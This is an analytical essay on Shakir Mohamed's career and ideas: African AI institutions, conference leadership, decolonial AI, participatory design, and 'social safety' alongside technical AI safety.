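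At another workshop in Lagos, participants discussed how to persuade African businesses and investors to replace Western funding for AI on the continent. Nigatu (2026) reports in *An Introspective Look at the African AI Landscape* that they also disagreed about whether to pursue rapid growth through private investment or slower growth led by communities. Nigatu criticises efforts that merely add African languages to large data collections, calling this form of inclusion "borderline theatrical". The Indaba gave Nigatu one of its main awards that year, which suggests that it tolerates such criticism.

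### Running the international conferences

Conferences matter more in machine learning than in most fields because researchers publish their most important work there. Mohamed wrote in his 2017 report that the leading conferences accept only about 15–20% of papers. He complained that South African institutions nevertheless rewarded journal articles over conference papers. He also complained that the funding rules discouraged universities from working together by splitting the payment for a joint paper between them.

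Mohamed was a programme chair of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2019, its senior programme chair in 2020 and its general chair in 2021. In 2022 he was one of the general chairs of NeurIPS. Programme chairs recruit senior reviewers, set the rules for reviewing and make the final decisions on papers. A general chair is responsible for the whole event, including its organising team, budget and format.

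ICLR 2020 was planned for Addis Ababa and would have been the first of the field's main conferences to take place in Africa. In 2016, Mohamed and Paquet had decided against this kind of event, but by 2020 the Indaba had held three meetings and there was a larger community of African researchers to attend.

The pandemic forced the organisers to move the conference online. About 5,600 people took part, roughly double the number who had gone to New Orleans the year before (about 2,700), though joining online takes much less commitment than travelling for a week. The online format opened the conference to people who could not have paid for the journey or obtained a visa, but Ethiopian students lost the chance to meet the field's leading researchers in their own country. ICLR finally met in Africa in 2023, in Kigali.

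The choice of Addis Ababa had already raised another problem, which Mohamed discussed in a 2019 essay on LGBT freedoms and machine-learning events in East Africa. Ethiopia criminalises same-sex relations, as does Kenya, where the Indaba was due to meet that August. LGBT researchers had good reason to worry about attending. But moving the events would have excluded many African researchers, including LGBT people who live under these laws all year. The Indaba went ahead in Nairobi, and ICLR kept its plan to meet in Addis Ababa until the pandemic.

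Mohamed has also served on the boards of ICLR, NeurIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning, on the Royal Society's diversity committee and on the Ada Lovelace Institute's oversight board. He chaired the international scientific advisory committee for Canada's national AI strategy and held honorary positions at Cambridge and University College London. All of these terms were due to end by 2025. He is still a trustee of the Indaba and has chaired its board, but its latest impact report does not list him as chair, and Emily Muller signed the trustees' message.

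### A proposal for testing AI in Africa

In September 2026 Mohamed returned to Wits to give a memorial lecture for Barry Dwolatzky, a professor in the school where he had studied. There he announced a scholarship for students from Lenasia, Eldorado Park and Soweto. He was still working out the details in October.

He spoke about trust, which he defined as "the willingness to rely on what you cannot see, cannot check". According to Wits University's *Trust ís the technology* (2026), he asked the audience to imagine an engineering graduate leaving the same hall in 2046. In one future, she depends on sophisticated systems from abroad and has little chance to question whether they suit her country. In the other, the machines are not much better, but people keep the power to decide. Local people do the research, communities help to shape the technology, and their objections can change it.

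He proposed three institutions. An evaluation institute would test AI systems under local conditions and publish the results. A national deployment observatory would track where and when organisations put AI systems into use. A public-interest laboratory would build AI systems because, he said, "you cannot evaluate what you cannot make".

The first two fit together well because testers first need to know which systems clinics have installed, and patients, who cannot check the software themselves, have more reason to rely on it if somebody else has tested it. The argument for the laboratory is less convincing as he put it, because the meteorologists who judged DeepMind's rainfall forecasts did not need to know how to build the model. However, DeepMind's researchers designed and ran that comparison, and an independent institute would need people with the same skills.

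Mohamed said he wanted the evaluation institute to be outside the companies that build AI because he works for one of them. Those companies have an interest in favourable results. The testing could affect his own employer, since he included weather services among the users whose systems need testing, and Google DeepMind shares its forecasts with weather services. He suggested Wits as the best place for the institute. A university would give it some distance from the companies, but it would also need access to the systems it wanted to test and money from other sources, which the Indaba has found only in part.

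In his October interview with Wits University, Mohamed favoured using foreign technology where it gives African countries an advantage and building "where others are not going to build for us". Independent tests would help governments tell when each approach applies.

Mohamed's case rests partly on the claim that no independent institution in Africa evaluates the AI systems used in the continent's schools, clinics, courts and weather services and publishes the results. Some African researchers already do part of this work. Marivate spent a 2026 sabbatical on better ways to evaluate systems for African languages. Akinbobola Adegboyega, a master's student at a Nigerian university, tested how well four language models preserve emotion when translating Yorùbá and identified six kinds of failure, according to the Deep Learning Indaba. These projects test what models can do, but they do not audit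 systems that hospitals or courts have put into use. Kenya joined an international network of government AI safety institutes in 2024, but a government body would not be independent when it tested the state's own systems. Mohamed's claim therefore seems to hold for an institution with the full remit he described.

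## From decolonial AI to participation: his work on AI and society

Mohamed's 2026 proposals for African institutions draw on ideas about technology and power that he had been publishing since 2018. He developed them while still working on medical and weather models.

### An essay about a word he distrusted

In October 2018, Mohamed argued in *Decolonising Artificial Intelligence*, a short essay on his blog, that AI is much less global than its researchers like to think, because it remains confined to a few places and people (Mohamed, 2018). He expected calls to "decolonise" the field and wanted to work out what they would mean.

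Decolonisation originally meant returning land and self-government to colonised peoples. Applied to knowledge, the word is vaguer, and Mohamed set out three meanings, citing Jansen's *As by Fire*, a 2017 book on South African universities:

- Decentring means that people stop treating Europe, or the West, as the point of reference. The writer Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o refused to accept English as the unquestioned language of teaching. Technologists could similarly look for problems in their own towns and not only in Silicon Valley.
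- The additive view keeps existing knowledge but gives proper weight to other traditions. Mohamed warned against inviting new voices in and then leaving them at the edge.
- Critical engagement means asking where established knowledge comes from, whose interests it supports and whom it silences.

He thought critical engagement was the most relevant to AI. But researchers were already doing such work under the names of fairness, transparency and safety, close to the technical problems, so he described himself as "conflicted" and questioned whether decolonisation was useful as a tool.

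Tuck and Yang's *Decolonization Is Not a Metaphor* (2012) argues that decolonization means giving back Indigenous land and life, and that the word loses this meaning when people use it for every kind of social improvement. Mohamed agreed, and complained that people often used the word as empty symbolism or to mark out an enemy. He also worried that it was replacing "transformation", his preferred word for deep social and institutional change, and distracting people from that work. He asked for simpler language, but still signed the essay "Shakir, decolonising the mind".

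At this stage he mostly proposed openness, through free software, open data and "publishing more, not less". He had in mind a prediction by the investor Kai-Fu Lee that poorer countries would become economically dependent on China or the United States, whichever supplied their AI. Openness only partly addresses this danger, because open software lets a country inspect and adapt a system but does not supply the computers or engineers needed to run it.

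Mohamed was less hesitant a year later. In his 2019 talk *Machinery of Grace*, he warned of a "technological colonialism" that takes resources, talent and money and leaves little behind. As a rough measure of the imbalance, he said Britain had about 4,000 researchers per million people, South Africa 400 and Ghana closer to 40. He called for a "critical practice" of machine learning, which would include admitting that the best solution to a problem may not need complex technology.

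### Decolonial AI

Mohamed made the full argument in a journal article with Marie-Therese Png, a doctoral student at Oxford who had advised the United Nations on technology, and William Isaac, a colleague at DeepMind. *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) proposed that AI researchers use the history of colonialism to anticipate harm. All three contributed equally, so the article's differences from the essay may be due as much to Png and Isaac as to any change in Mohamed's views.

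Their main concept is coloniality, meaning patterns of power and knowledge that began under colonial rule and outlasted it. Following the sociologist Aníbal Quijano, they look for these patterns in authority, the economy, gender and sexuality, and knowledge. They distinguish ending colonial rule over territory from undoing the structures it left behind, and say their paper concerns the structures. This clarifies what they mean by decolonization, but it doesn't answer Tuck and Yang, who objected to extending the word beyond land.

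Mohamed and colleagues also divide the world into metropoles, where power is concentrated, and peripheries, which have less power and contest the metropoles' authority. They suggest that technology companies are metropoles today, with consumers and civil society at the periphery. In 2018 Mohamed had criticised the "too-easy narrative" of metropole against south. He and his colleagues use the distinction anyway, but warn that it can oversimplify people's lives and tempt scholars to speak for the oppressed.

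They identify three kinds of harm. Algorithmic oppression occurs when automated systems reinforce the subordination of one group to another. For example, some hate speech detectors classed Black and queer slang as toxic, so they could silence people they are supposed to protect.

Algorithmic exploitation occurs when the organisations around AI take unfair advantage of people who are often already marginalised. The paper's example is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that tested its tools in the Nigerian election of 2015 and the Kenyan election of 2017, partly because those countries had weaker data protection laws than Britain. Mohamed and colleagues write that the company intended to use the tools later in American and British elections. The dates don't fit well, since Kenya voted after both the Brexit referendum and the US presidential election of 2016. But this doesn't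 affect their complaint about weaker legal protection, or their question of why the company's conduct caused an international outcry only once it affected Western democracies.

Mohamed and his co-authors use "algorithmic dispossession" to mean policies that concentrate power, assets or rights in the hands of a minority. One example is the 2019 G20 summit, where India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign the Osaka Track, a declaration on international data flows, because they did not think it represented their interests. This is mixed evidence of dispossession, because those three governments were at the summit and could refuse, while most poorer countries had no seat there.

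### What the history adds

Critics could accept all of these harms and still ask why anyone needs colonial history to understand them. The paper's introduction describes an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It used a patient's health spending as a sign of need, and so turned away Black patients at a higher rate than white ones. If two patients are equally ill, but the health system has spent $8,000 on one and $5,000 on the other, an algorithm that ranks them by spending will put the first ahead. An engineer could fix this by measuring illness directly, without knowing anything about colonialism.

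Png rejected this separation. In Engadget's *DeepMind and Oxford University researchers on how to 'decolonize' AI*, she asks how anyone can reduce racial or gender bias in technology without understanding its roots in "very long histories of colonialism". Her argument overstates what is needed to fix this algorithm. But history helps explain why spending on the two patients might differ, and a team that knew this history might have distrusted spending as a measure from the start.

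This is roughly what "foresight" means in the paper. The paper offers little evidence that the method can identify harms in advance, though, because most of its cases are harms that other people had already found. In a fair test, researchers would use the theory to predict the failures of new systems, then compare their predictions with those of a team using an ordinary risk assessment.

### Three tactics, and the problem of working for DeepMind

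The paper then proposes three tactics. One is "critical technical practice", a term from Agre's 1997 work, which means questioning a system's hidden assumptions throughout its development, whereas many teams leave such questions to a separate impact assessment. It also includes using AI to expose injustice. Chen and colleagues, for instance, had studied how mortality and psychiatric readmission varied with patients' race, gender and type of insurance.

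"Reverse tutelage" means that people at the centre learn from those at the margins. Mohamed and colleagues cite a case in which affected users exposed faults in a program that scored comments for toxicity, and its developers documented improvements in later versions.

The last tactic is to renew "affective and political communities", groups held together by solidarity and friendship that can shape how they use AI and contest or reverse decisions about it. The paper's examples include the Deep Learning Indaba, Data for Black Lives, Black in AI and Queer in AI.

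The paper repeats the three meanings of decolonisation from the 2018 essay almost unchanged, but its remedies differ more. Mohamed had mainly wanted open software and open science, whereas he and his co-authors now asked who had the power to decide. They concede that "a critical viewpoint may not have been the driver" of the practical methods they recommend, such as better documentation and citizens' juries, so his earlier question about what the word "decolonisation" adds still applies to those methods.

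Two of the three authors worked for DeepMind, a company that their own theory places at the centre of power. The company could adopt all of these tactics, including consulting communities, publishing the limitations of its models and sponsoring grassroots groups, without giving those communities or groups a veto over what it builds. The paper does warn against "predatory inclusion", in which people are brought in on terms that exploit them. It also asks for ways for marginalised groups to influence decisions, but it does not say what a company should have to do when such a group tells it to stop.

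In a September 2026 lecture reported by Wits University, Mohamed proposed an evaluation institute outside the AI companies. But the institute would need a regulator, or customers willing to heed its findings, to get a faulty product withdrawn.

### Fairness without the data

Mohamed also spoke on "Queering Machine Learning" at a Queer in AI workshop in 2020, according to his *Human-centred AI* page. He and other queer researchers then worked on a technical problem to which their own experience was relevant.

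Researchers usually check whether a model is fair by comparing its performance across groups, such as men and women. This requires knowing who belongs to which group, but data sets rarely record sexuality. Suppose that a model makes decisions about 10,000 people, of whom 500 are gay. It makes errors for 30% of the gay people and 10% of everyone else, which is 150 errors plus 950, or 11% overall. A developer whose data doesn't record sexuality sees only the 11%, which is close to the 10% for everyone else.

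Adding the column is not always a good solution. Some people do not want to disclose their sexuality, and in countries that criminalise same-sex relations, a leaked record could endanger them. Mohamed (2023) added in his conference keynote, *Machine learning with social purpose*, that some characteristics are hard to define or may be "fundamentally unknowable".

He said the group did not have all the answers but had clearly concluded that developers should find ways for marginalised and vulnerable communities to help solve the problem. Such communities can point out kinds of harm that a developer would never think to measure. Their reports are less useful for estimating how often a harm occurs, because volunteers are not a random sample and the people in most danger may be the least willing to come forward. Mohamed also argued that making tools better for the most vulnerable makes them better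 for everyone. That may often be true, but he gave no evidence for it in the talk.

### What counts as participation

"Participation" could easily become as vague as "decolonisation", but Mohamed defined it more carefully. In his sense, people participate when they help design a system and researchers are willing to change what they work on in response. He excluded paying people to label data or rate a model's answers. He described community participation in AI as minimal. His reading list for the talk included *Power to the People?*, a paper he co-wrote on the opportunities and challenges of participatory AI.

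His own rainfall study only partly meets this standard. In the keynote he called the meteorologists' part in it "expert participation", but they ranked finished forecasts, which is much closer to rating than to design. The stronger evidence of participation is that the team built the model around forecasters' need for accurate predictions of heavy rain up to 90 minutes ahead. The public, whom those forecasts are meant to protect, had no part in the study as he described it.

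### When better forecasts do harm

Mohamed cited other forecasts to show why the people affected should have a say. In north-eastern Brazil and Zimbabwe, he said, scientists produced better rainfall forecasts to help poor farmers. Bank managers used them to protect the banks by refusing credit to farmers who would otherwise have received it.

For example, suppose a farmer asks a bank for $100 to buy seed, and the bank would get $120 back, or nothing if there is a drought. If the chance of drought is 10%, the bank can expect $108 on average, so it makes the loan. If a good forecast raises that chance to 40%, the expected repayment falls to $72 and the bank refuses. The farmer then can't afford to plant, even though there is still a 60% chance of adequate rain.

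Making the forecast more accurate would not remove the bank's incentive. The farmer might be better off with drought insurance, or with a rule that limits how lenders use seasonal forecasts. Mohamed thinks refusing the loans left these farmers at greater risk, though arguably it sometimes saves a farmer from a debt that a drought would make impossible to repay.

His third case was Peru, where he said a forecast of El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, and the prospect of a weak season encouraged fishing companies to lay off workers sooner. TIME, describing his example the same year, reported instead that the fishing industry often misinterpreted or ignored the forecasts, partly because scientists did not know how to communicate with fishermen.

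The two versions suggest different remedies. Scientists should explain the forecasts better if fishermen misunderstood them, but if companies understood them well enough to cut jobs early, a clearer explanation might only have sped up the layoffs.

Broad, Pfaff and Glantz (2002), in *Effective & Equitable Dissemination of Seasonal-to-Interannual Climate Forecasts*, studied the Peruvian fishery during the 1997–98 El Niño and found problems of both kinds. Some people had limited access to the forecasts or understood them poorly, and there were also "unintended reactions". Their abstract does not mention layoffs, but it lists labour and industry separately among the groups whose welfare a forecaster might count. Both versions of Mohamed's example are therefore plausible. The study gives less support to the detail about jobs than to his general point that a forecast can benefit society on average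 while hurting some of the people in it.

In the keynote he then said that a pattern emerges from such cases in which "better models lead to greater harm". Three examples chosen because they went wrong cannot show how common the pattern is. Many farmers and fishermen have presumably benefited from forecasts.

### The sociotechnical stack

To help researchers think about such effects, Mohamed proposed a "sociotechnical stack", borrowing the software engineer's habit of dividing a system into layers. AIhub's *#ICML2023 invited talk* (2023) lists the four layers, and the keynote gives examples of the work that belongs in each:

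| Layer | Examples of the work |
|---|---|
| Research and innovation | Studying bias in data, reporting a model's limitations |
| Deployment and commercialisation | Outside audits, protecting privacy |
| Governance and accountability | Technical standards, rights for the workers who label data |
| Community and cooperation | Designing systems with the public, trade unions, protection for whistleblowers |

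The farmers' case shows how the stack might help a scientist see problems that a focus on accuracy alone would miss. At the research layer, the forecast was a success. The trouble began at deployment, when banks obtained the forecast, and nothing at the governance layer stopped them from using it against the farmers. At the community layer, someone could have asked the farmers beforehand what would happen if their lenders saw the forecast too.

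Mohamed called the stack a first draft, and it works better as a checklist than as a theory. Each layer of a software stack depends on the one beneath it in a defined way, but he did not specify how his layers constrain one another or which should prevail when they conflict. They would conflict, for example, if a community objected to a system that had passed its audits.

### Safety and the "runaway train"

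Mohamed's stated views on AI safety follow from the same concerns. In their 2020 paper, he and his colleagues criticised the Asilomar principles, an early set of AI guidelines from 2017. They agreed that the guidelines' main subjects, autonomous weapons and the safety of AI with broad human-like abilities, were critical. But they objected that the guidelines did not take into account that conflict zones in developing countries face the risks to peace and security first, and did not address whose values the guidelines represented.

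Technical safety researchers often study the gap between what designers want a system to do and what it does. Mohamed and his co-authors asked who decides what designers should want. A system can follow its instructions exactly and still do harm, as a bank's lending software would if it used the drought forecast above. So they wanted researchers to discuss "social safety" alongside technical safety.

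In the 2023 keynote he said that safety work is "incomplete" without the people it is meant to keep safe. This is compatible with technical research, which participation could not replace. Farmers can explain how a refused loan would affect them, but inspecting a neural network for a fault that appears only in rare conditions requires technical expertise.

In October 2026, amid widespread alarm that AI might destroy humanity, he told Wits University that his greatest worry was a sense that "we are on a runaway train" and that people no longer have choices. He acknowledged growing concern about security, bias and economic inequality, but said people could still choose which institutions they work in, what values they promote and what standards they hold others to. He had made much the same argument in 2023, when he told machine-learning researchers that nothing in their field was inevitable.

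In the published interview, he did not say how likely he thinks a catastrophe is or whether AI companies should slow down. His argument is compatible with either answer, since slowing down is also a choice. A research director can act on the argument more easily than most people, because a senior scientist can refuse a project or change employers. A farmer denied a loan by a bank that uses a forecast may not even know why.

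Mohamed suggests closing that distance with the "barefoot scientist", who leaves the laboratory and spends time in the communities that science is meant to serve. He believes that combining the communities' knowledge with the scientist's produces something "much richer and stronger". Such visits would probably have revealed that the farmers depended on credit. But by his definition of participation, the scientist would also have to be willing to change or drop the project because of what the farmers said.
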